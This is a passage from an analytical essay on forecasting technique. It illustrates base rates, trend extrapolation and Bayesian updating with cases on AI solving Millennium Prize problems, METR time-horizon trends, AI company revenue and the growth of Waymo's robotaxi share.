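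Even so, the 18% estimate is based on a single solution. A 95% confidence interval around a count of one is about 0.03 to 5.6, so the five-year chance could be anywhere from 0.5% to 66%.

A larger class gives some support to the middle of that range. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the conjectures AI Impacts collected from mentions on Wikipedia had a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half were still open after that long. At that rate, the chance that mathematicians solve at least one of six in five years is 16%. The data have biases in both directions. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, while especially hard conjectures may become more famous.

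The median forecasts for 2030 were also close to this, at 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. (FRI asked only about solutions involving AI, and the institute's waiting period shortens the time available, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

Then, within about 15 months of the survey, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a Navier–Stokes proof that fits the official wording of the problem. At a base rate of one solution per 154 problem-years, the chance of at least two solutions in that time was about 1 in 900. At one per 700, it was about 1 in 17,000. If only the Riemann proof counts, the result is much less surprising, since the chance of at least one solution was 5% at the first rate and 1% at the second.

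Every count was flawed because it covered nearly all years when people worked without capable AI. A constant rate assumes that the solvers stay roughly the same, and they were already changing. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the summer of 2025 as an inflection point and reports that AI models later solved over half of First Proof, a set of research problems. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. More people were also joining in. Quanta Magazine (2026) profiles Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service contractor and took six months off for mathematics, partly because language models were getting so capable. He became one of the most prolific commenters on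 a website devoted to Paul Erdős's problems.

### How often technologies jump

A forecaster worried about this sort of break can look for a base rate of such breaks. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 technological trends and measured each jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later somebody reaches 800. At the old rate that would have taken 100 years, so the jump arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years and "robust" if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

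Ten events qualified, including the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump. The investigators had looked for trends that seemed likely to have jumps, so they treat 32% as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 big jumps among 50 technologies. Its author guesses that four of those jumps would pass AI Impacts' tests, a rate of 8% of the technologies, and suspects that even this may be too high.

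Here too, the forecast depends on the choice of unit. Large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, but they made up 1.4% of new data points and 14% of all progress. For an AI benchmark that gets a new record every month, the yearly rate gives a 0.1% chance of a jump in the next year, while 1.4% per record gives about 16%. Many of the historical trends cover centuries in which little happened, so a rate per year is probably a poor guide to a field that moves this fast.

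Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found two patterns that help more than the average rate:

- **Jumps often come with a change of speed.** Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect more fast progress, not a return to the old rate.
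- **Gradual progress can look sudden when there is a threshold.** Aeroplanes improved steadily for years, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was then about four times as fast as the best liners. Anyone who had followed aeroplanes instead of crossing times could have seen it coming.

The Millennium problems probably have a threshold of this kind. AI can get much better at mathematics without changing the count of solved prize problems. When a sudden result does come, the technology behind it may still have improved gradually. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the AlexNet system won a major contest in 2012.

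### Did base rates mislead forecasters about AI?

Sempere suspects that forecasters have adapted to a period of comparative technological stagnation, as startups adapted to low interest rates. Predicting no change works well until change comes, and scoring does little to correct the habit. He imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. In every quiet year, a forecaster who says 0% scores slightly better than one who correctly says 2%. Even after 50 years with exactly one catastrophe, the 0% forecaster's average Brier score is only slightly worse, at 0.0200 compared with 0.0196. On this view, base rates from slow decades led people to misjudge AI, and their good track records made them more confident in those judgments.

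Another explanation is that the method is sound but the reference class was poorly chosen. Kahneman's case for the outside view applies only "if the reference class is properly chosen". Davidson's results support this, because his outside-view estimate rises from about 4% to 15% when he counts growth in computing power instead of years. Forecasting from current details didn't reliably do better, either. A Scientific American article that praised AI as a research assistant still described it as "nowhere near" solving major open problems in mathematics, and the proofs of autumn 2026 made that assessment outdated too.

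But in hindsight, people can blame any failed base rate on the forecaster's choice of class and never on the method. That criticism is fair only if someone could have chosen a better class in August 2025. Forecasters could have noticed then that AI was changing who solved mathematical problems, but turning this into a number was much harder. When FRI asked Mayland whether AI's progress on mathematical benchmarks was a useful reference class, he replied, "The honest answer here is I don't know." He thought the hardest FrontierMath problems were somewhat closer to the prize problems than Olympiad questions were, but nobody had a rate for converting one into the other. He still gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because of what Google DeepMind's chief executive had said about the company's progress.

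So the problem in this case was the reference class, but Sempere's worry is still reasonable. The classes with the most data usually come from periods of slower change, and forecasters who want a respectable number will keep using them.

### Using several classes

The practical approach is to calculate the base rate from several classes before choosing one, as Hickman does with decompositions, and to publish all the results. For the Millennium problems, the three counts gave 4%, 16% and 18%. Readers who see all three know that the choice of class matters and can reject the 4% for a stated reason.

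A narrow spread between base rates isn't always reassuring. The 16% and 18% are close, but both describe mathematics done almost entirely by unaided people, so their agreement isn't evidence about what AI will do. At least one reference class should differ from the others in whatever seems most likely to change.

Forecasters can use past results to adjust the weights. Davidson gave each version of his model an initial weight, then reduced it if that version had assigned a high probability to AGI arriving by now. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights on Laplace's rule and the version with a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. Laplace's rule gave only a 1.4% chance of 70 years without AGI, while the other version gave 81%. The weight on Laplace's rule therefore falls from 50% to under 2%.

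The same method lets a forecaster allow for a break without predicting one. In August 2025, someone could have put 95% of the weight on a rate of one solution per 154 problem-years and 5% on the possibility that AI had made solutions ten times as frequent. The five-year forecast would have risen only from 18% to 21%. After the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, the weight on the faster rate would have risen from 5% to about 80%. With the Riemann proof alone, it would have reached 30%. The tenfold figure is a guess, but a forecaster who gave no weight to any faster rate would still be using the old rate after both proofs.

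## Extending a trend

Counting past cases gives a base rate for an event that either happens or doesn't. For a quantity that changes over time, such as a benchmark score, a company's revenue or the self-driving share of taxi rides, the base rate is a growth rate. The forecaster measures that rate from past data and starts by assuming it will continue, whatever is driving the growth.

The forecaster chooses a measure, a scale on which past growth looks like a straight line, and how many past years to include. After fitting the line, the forecaster widens the range around it to allow for noise and for a change in the trend. Fitting the line is easy, but each of the other choices can change the forecast several-fold.

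### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by December 31. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she gave the current record as 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. If horizons double every T months, the record a year later is about:

5 hours × 2^(12/T)

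Doubling every seven months, roughly the pace since 2019, gives 16 hours, and doubling every four months gives 40. Cotra wasn't sure whether the faster recent pace was real, so she chose a median of 24 hours, which implies a doubling time of 5.3 months. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours (doubling every 7.6 months) and her 80th was 40 hours (every 4 months), so the range between them covered little more than the uncertainty about the pace.

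Within weeks METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The point estimates implied a doubling time of two months, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end was barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks than to the 12-hour estimate. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March Cotra wrote that 24 hours by the end of the year was no longer very plausible and guessed over 100, if METR could still measure it.

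METR published its latest figures on November 20, using a new suite with longer tasks. The title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the task length matches Cotra's original 80th percentile and is well below her revised guess. The comparison is rough because the tasks are new, and a longer horizon could still appear before the end of December. So far, though, her January forecast was somewhat low and her March one was too high.

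### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

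ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is always shorter, and with β = 0.6 it is about a fifth as long.

The result measures how difficult a task the AI can do, not how long it can work alone. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR timed were also new to each task, as a freelancer would be on the first day, and someone who already knew the code would be quicker. The AI's chance of success varies between tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent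 on the rest.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. On big software jobs that are easy to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon at about 20 times the one on METR's suite. Its author had expected about four times. On real work inside AI companies, Naam found horizons far shorter than extrapolations from benchmarks suggest. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment, such as one in which AI models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone forecasting "what AI can do in a week" needs to specify the type of work before picking a growth rate.

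### Why long tasks blur the estimate

Finding the task length at which an AI fails half the time requires tasks that it fails. As models come to pass most of the suite, only a few such tasks are left to determine the position of the curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that when the suite had just 14 tasks in the range that mattered, passing one or two more raised a model's horizon significantly.

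Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update of the suite, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for such errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the differences between people would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would move the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length, for instance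 if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test that.

Cotra has a more basic doubt about long horizons, which is that large projects can be divided into smaller tasks. Two people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a team can split up a month-long software project, and nearly always splits up a year-long one. METR already doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. If most large projects consist of smaller tasks, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. Still, a forecast of a 2,000-hour horizon may be about a quantity that nobody can define well.

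### Choosing a scale

**Logarithmic scales** suit quantities that grow by multiplying. Each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so regular doubling makes a straight line. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted time horizons much better than a linear curve or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because growth hadn't slowed, so small changes in the data would have greatly changed the estimated ceiling.

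Equal steps along a straight trend line can differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Revenue also belongs on a logarithmic scale, but total revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if no company's growth rate rises. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. Todd attributes this to Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic grows tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company earns $20 billion and grows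 3.5-fold a year while another earns $10 billion and grows tenfold, their total grows 5.7-fold in the first year and 7.3-fold in the second. Extending each company's trend separately and adding up the revenues is better than extending the total, though in this example the total passes $1.2 trillion after two years, so the tenfold rate can't last long.

Multiplying out the growth is also a useful check. Cotra forecast $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 and called it roughly a fivefold increase. Her baseline was $30.5 billion, so the forecast is a 3.6-fold increase. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion.

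**Logit scales** suit percentages, which can't keep doubling because they stop at 100%. The logit of a score p is the logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Logit step |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 0.81 |

On the logit scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is nearly as large as one from 10% to 20%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that some forecasts were too slow because forecasters didn't fully appreciate this and treated the first rise like one from 10% to 12%. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Adding two points a year gives 14% five years later, while repeating the same logit increase each year gives 60%.

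The choice between a linear and a logit scale matters much less for scores in the middle of the range. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI measured OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, at about 19%. The best score a year later was 40%. Another year at the same pace gives 61% on a linear scale and 66% on a logit scale. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Both projections were too low because progress had become faster, not because of the choice of scale.

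A logit also assumes that 100% is achievable. If a tenth of the problems are faulty, ln(p/(0.9 − p)) is a better choice.

Forecasters can extend the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of extending each benchmark separately. The index combined 37 benchmarks when Cotra made her forecasts. Its top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169. She calculated that a score of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath, but she forecast 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top.

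### Choosing a window

A long window includes more models, so chance affects the fitted rate less. A short one leaves out the years when companies were building AI differently. METR's two versions of its suite give these results, each starting from 5 hours and running for a year:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Horizon after a year | Doubling time, new suite | Horizon after a year |
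|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 23 hours | 131 days | 35 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 51 hours | 89 days | 87 hours |

(The new suite's figure for the longest window uses old estimates for models from before 2023. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, but it is nearer six and a half.)

On the new suite, the forecast ranges from 18 to 87 hours depending only on the window. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours is close to what the middle window gave on the old suite, the only one available at the time. METR published the new suite two weeks later, and the change in tasks raised the middle window's forecast by half. METR gives no confidence interval for either of the estimates since 2024, which use the fewest models.

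In early 2025 forecasters had to make this choice with even less data. Todd writes that it was unclear whether the faster pace since 2024 would continue or return to the older one, and that many of his forecasts ended up halfway between. The evidence was still modest that August, when Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that progress would be much faster, with horizons reaching eight hours by then, but this hadn't happened.

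Todd also cites Epoch AI's finding that progress had sped up. This second measure strengthens the evidence, but both measures rely on benchmarks and could exaggerate the speed-up if companies were training their models on similar problems. The tasks themselves may also explain part of the change in time horizons. Leading models went from about four minutes with GPT-4 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a range that Nguyen and Fithian found unusually easy. But that can't explain the growth from one hour to a work week, and Todd concludes that AI has stayed on the faster trend.

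Some forecasters still used the slower pace, or one close to it, in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.5 hours in December, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours, and Todd forecast 6 hours.

### Did progress speed up again?

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the rise in scores since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period began in March 2024, so it was already part of the fast trend. If the estimate is right, progress at Anthropic has now accelerated twice.

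Other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that readers can't fully judge this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

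dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that another explanation also fits it well: a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. A jump adds the same amount to every later forecast, while a steeper slope adds more each year, so the two explanations' forecasts move further apart over time.

METR's public time horizons show much less acceleration. If the horizon tracks the index, doubling the pace should cut a four-month doubling time to two months, and a pace of 1.4 times should cut it to 2.9 months, but the November figure was 3.6 months. One company may be pulling ahead of the rest, or its unreleased models may not have reached the public chart yet. But the evidence doesn't support applying Anthropic's twofold speed-up to the whole industry.

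### Reversion, continuation or acceleration

Growth may return to its slower pace because of the way companies scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from automatic scores. Companies can quickly raise its share of their computing budget from almost nothing to a large part, but only once. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that horizons had been growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026.

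The default forecast is that the trend will continue, because it has lasted through changes in the methods behind it. Todd argued in early 2025 that initial training, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and better agent software would all keep producing progress through 2028, and so far they have.

The argument for acceleration is that AI now does part of the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help a doubling of overall progress would take:

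1. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms take experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, researchers' speed has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

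Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Cotra expects the speed-up to compound as AI improves, but her third step also counts against runaway growth, because AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up so far.

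After a year, a trend that starts at 40 hours reaches about 130 hours if it doubles every seven months, about 400 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and about 2,600, more than a working year, if it doubles every two months. Continuation deserves the most weight for forecasts up to a year ahead, because it has the best record and the public data still fit it. Acceleration deserves more weight than reversion, because METR has measured some acceleration at one company, while the slowdown remains a prediction.

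### Widening the interval

Statistical software gives an interval for the fitted line, but that interval assumes that the trend won't change. A better one adds the other sources of error. For Cotra's question, using only data from before her forecast, the standard deviations (typical errors) might be:

- **The fitted rate: 0.3 doublings over the year.** This comes from METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023.
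- **Measuring a single model: 0.9 doublings.** METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to 21.
- **A change of trend: 1 doubling.** This is a judgment, based on how much the different windows disagree.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, here √(0.3² + 0.9² + 1²) = 1.4 doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 20th and 80th percentiles are 0.84 standard deviations from the middle, or about 1.2 doublings. Around a median of 23 hours, the range is about 10 to 51 hours. Including only the error in the fitted rate would have given 19 to 27 hours.

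The wording of the question can then shift the whole range. Cotra was forecasting the longest horizon that METR would report, so one measurement that came out too high could set the record, and low measurements wouldn't offset it. But METR doesn't test every model, which makes a high record less likely. Its list of horizons, as updated in May 2026, had none for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

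## Combining the base rate with current evidence

A forecaster starts with a probability from a base rate or trend line, then adjusts it for current evidence, such as a company's announcement or a regulator's decision. Bayes' rule shows how much to adjust it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of the chance that an event will happen to the chance that it won't.

### Updating by odds

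A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a company will release a certain model by June, then learns that the company has booked a large venue. If that news is four times as likely when a release is coming, the likelihood ratio is 4, so odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, and the new probability is 4/13, or 31%. The same news would raise a 50% forecast to 80%, but a 1% forecast only to 4%.

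The absence of expected evidence also changes the forecast. If the company would book a venue before 80% of releases and in 20% of other cases, finding no booking has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. This lowers the 10% forecast to under 3%.

Sometimes a forecaster can get the likelihood ratio by counting past cases. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of course slides, gives the hypothetical example of a Federal Reserve official who voices concern about unemployment three times as often before interest-rate cuts as at other times. If the odds of a cut were even, hearing that concern raises them to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability.

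With no record of past cases to count, the likelihood ratio is a guess, but you can also use the rule in reverse to check a forecast by working out the ratio it implies. Dan Mayland gave a 40% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Reaching 40% requires evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 16 if the base rate is 4%, or 3 if it is 18%. Anyone who thinks the evidence of 2025 is too weak for a ratio of 16 has to defend the higher base rate or lower the forecast.

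### Counting evidence once

Two independent reports with a ratio of four each multiply the odds by 16, which raises the forecast from 10% to 64%. But if the second outlet copied the first, its report was equally likely to appear either way, so its ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 31%, where the first report put it. If the second reporter instead phoned the company and got a vague confirmation, the ratio might be 1.5, which would raise the forecast to 40%.

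The forecaster therefore has to estimate the second ratio as if the first report were already known. For AI news, this usually means tracing a story back to its origin, because a dozen articles about one benchmark score are one piece of evidence.

Mayland's forecast had a case like this. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a prize problem. Later press coverage suggested the problem was Navier–Stokes. The coverage made the claim more specific, but it was separate evidence only if the journalists had learned something that didn't originate with DeepMind.

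### A company leader's prediction

Hassabis's remark was the biggest influence on Mayland's 40% forecast. Mayland described this part of forecasting as "a bullshit filter". How far such a remark should move the odds depends on how often the leader would say the same thing if it weren't true. Executives often would, because ambitious predictions attract investors and staff. If Hassabis would make such a remark 60% of the time when success was near and 40% of the time when it wasn't, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5, which moves an 18% forecast to 25%.

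His timing was good for the field, since OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, but less good for his own company.

Leaders' interests can also change. In 2016 Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that private car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities by 2025 (Fortune, 2016). Nine years later Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, said he would be surprised if self-driving cars provided 10% of Lyft's business by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). Zimmer's prediction suited a young company promoting a vision of the future, while Lyft still relied on human drivers when Risher made his. A prediction from Risher that driverless cars would take half of Lyft's business would deserve a higher likelihood ratio, because it would go against his own interest.

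### The self-driving car forecast

Mayland also explained, from start to finish, how he forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2027 and 2030. After checking the definitions and the baseline of 0.27% at the end of 2024, he read about Waymo's history and looked at how quickly other technologies had spread. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end, and he thought robotaxis were just entering the steep part. A Goldman Sachs analysis and Waymo's own figures suggested that trips were doubling every year:

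end of 2027: 0.27% × 2³ = 2.2%

end of 2030: 0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3%

(If the question is about averages over each whole year, steady doubling gives nearer 1.7% and 13.6%.)

The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which is 27 times the baseline and would require tripling every year. Mayland suspected that the experts expected robotaxis to spread about as fast as AI improves. He thinks they will spread more slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another. Murphy and colleagues give the experts' median for 2030 as 20%, which is close to Mayland's forecast. The experts' medians imply that growth will slow to about 40% a year after 2027, while Mayland's forecast keeps doubling.

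He also asked whether the optimists had thought about how many cars somebody would have to build. He gave no figures, but a rough version is easy. Sacra reports that in November 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and provided over 500,000 trips a week, or about 18 trips per car per day. With 13.6 million US ride-hailing trips a day, the forecasts require:

| Share of trips | Driverless trips per day | Cars needed |
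|---|---|---|
| 2.2% (Mayland, 2027) | 0.30 million | 17,000 |
| 7.3% (experts, 2027) | 0.99 million | 56,000 |
| 17.3% (Mayland, 2030) | 2.35 million | 132,000 |

S&P Global Mobility (2025) expects US sales of self-driving cars and other light vehicles to reach only about 85,000 in 2035. If that's right, Mayland's own figure for 2030 also looks hard to reach, unless each car makes many more trips.

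His last step was a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and works out why. If his numbers were too low, he thought the most likely reason would be relaxed regulation combined with Elon Musk "flip[ping] a switch" that turned existing Teslas into robotaxis. If they were too high, he thought the reason would be a regulatory backlash caused by an accident.

One year without growth would halve both of his forecasts, to 1.1% and 8.6%. A pre-mortem is most useful when it changes the forecast range like this. If each year has a 15% chance of no growth, the chance of at least one such year by the end of 2027 is 39%. A forecaster could therefore keep 2.2% as the median and still assign a probability of nearly 40% to a share of about 1.1% or less.

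### Where the share stands now

Waymo passed 250,000 paid trips a week in April 2025 and announced 500,000 in March 2026. On November 17 a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million", according to FutureSearch, an AI forecaster. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, gave no weekly figure on either of its last two earnings calls. The lack of a figure is also evidence, because a company that has been announcing milestones is more likely to stop when growth is slow.

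FutureSearch nevertheless estimates 550,000 to 700,000 trips a week, partly because Waymo's driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. That rise is weaker evidence of growth in trips than it looks, because the share of Waymo's California miles driven without a passenger also rose, from 41% in the second quarter to 48% in the third (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Rides in California in September were 50% higher than a year earlier, well short of doubling.

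If the US market is still about 13.6 million trips a day, 500,000 to 700,000 trips a week is 0.5 to 0.7% of it. Yearly doubling from the end of 2024 would have brought the share to about 1% by now. Some of the shortfall arises because FRI calculated the baseline from Waymo's rides in April 2025, but yearly doubling from that month would still give 0.8%.

To reach Mayland's 2.2% by the end of 2027, the share would have to grow three- to fourfold in 13 months. Reaching the experts' 7.3% would take 10- to 14-fold growth. Trips by other companies will add to the share, but both forecasts look too high, and Mayland's looks much closer. Sherwood News reports that JPMorgan's analysts expect Waymo to have 7% of the US market by 2030. That requires growth of about 1.8-fold a year, close to its recent pace.

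People in Waymo's main cities could easily overestimate its national share. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) cites estimates from the data company YipitData that Waymo had 15% of ride-hailing bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles in June, and 16% in Phoenix. National growth depends heavily on opening new cities, as Mayland argued.

In August, California let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). But on November 11, the state's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *Waymo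 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) covers the same order, so a forecaster who reads both articles should count the ban once.

This is the kind of backlash Mayland imagined, and an earlier freeway pause gives some idea of its likely effect. By Hubbard's figures, weekly rides in California fell about 13% from their April peak to July and August, then reached a record in September after freeway service resumed. A pause of similar length would justify lowering the 2027 forecast a little, though a long ban could reduce rides much more.

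Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had been more optimistic. In February, Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported her target of one million weekly trips. Sacra puts the weekly figure at 450,000 in December 2025, so she was predicting only slightly more than another doubling. That was so close to the existing trend that it should hardly have changed anyone's forecast. FutureSearch gives less than a 10% chance that the next reported figure will reach a million.

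### When to update, and by how much

The best evidence on updating comes from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined forecasts by 515 volunteers on 481 questions. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question, which differed by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five, and changed their estimate by 11 points each time. On Brier's original scale, where lower is better, people who made small, frequent changes averaged 0.29, and people who made large, infrequent changes averaged 0.43.

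People who updated often were no more accurate than others at the start, but they improved while the question was open. People who made small changes had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Copying their small steps wouldn't help someone whose first forecast was bad. When the researchers recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if their changes had been 30% smaller, scores got up to 4% worse. Making the changes 20 to 30% larger improved scores by only 0.3%.

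That suggests slight underreaction to news. But a second test, which compares the amount of movement in forecasts with their initial uncertainty, showed too much movement on average. Both could be true if people react to noise and are too cautious about news that matters.

Hickman gives an example of overreaction from INFER, a forecasting platform used by the US government. In February 2023 forecasters noticed that Myanmar's military rulers had published election rules and planned to test voting machines. In under a month the crowd's forecast of an election that year rose from 35% to 58%, as if the news were 2.6 times as likely with an election coming as without one. No further signs appeared, and by December the forecast had fallen to roughly zero. One forecaster, Chinmay Ingalagavi, said it was easy to forget how much of the news he had already allowed for. A simple way to guard against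 this is to write down the developments that a forecast already assumes.

Experts can fail to notice evidence against their own views. Hickman describes Marc Koehler, a superforecaster and former US diplomat who had worked on China for years but did badly on questions about it. She thinks detailed knowledge makes it harder to notice when events have undermined one's view. This is only one person's experience, though Hickman says many superforecasters with a speciality report the same.

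Some forecasts should change even when there is no news. If an event has a constant rate of occurrence and a 50% chance of happening within a year, the chance that it happens by the end of that year falls to 29% after six quiet months and 16% after nine. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) explains why this steady drift isn't a mistake. As in a conditional tree, the possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to today's forecast. Here, a likely small fall balances an unlikely jump to 100%. This effect explains part of the decline in the Myanmar forecast.

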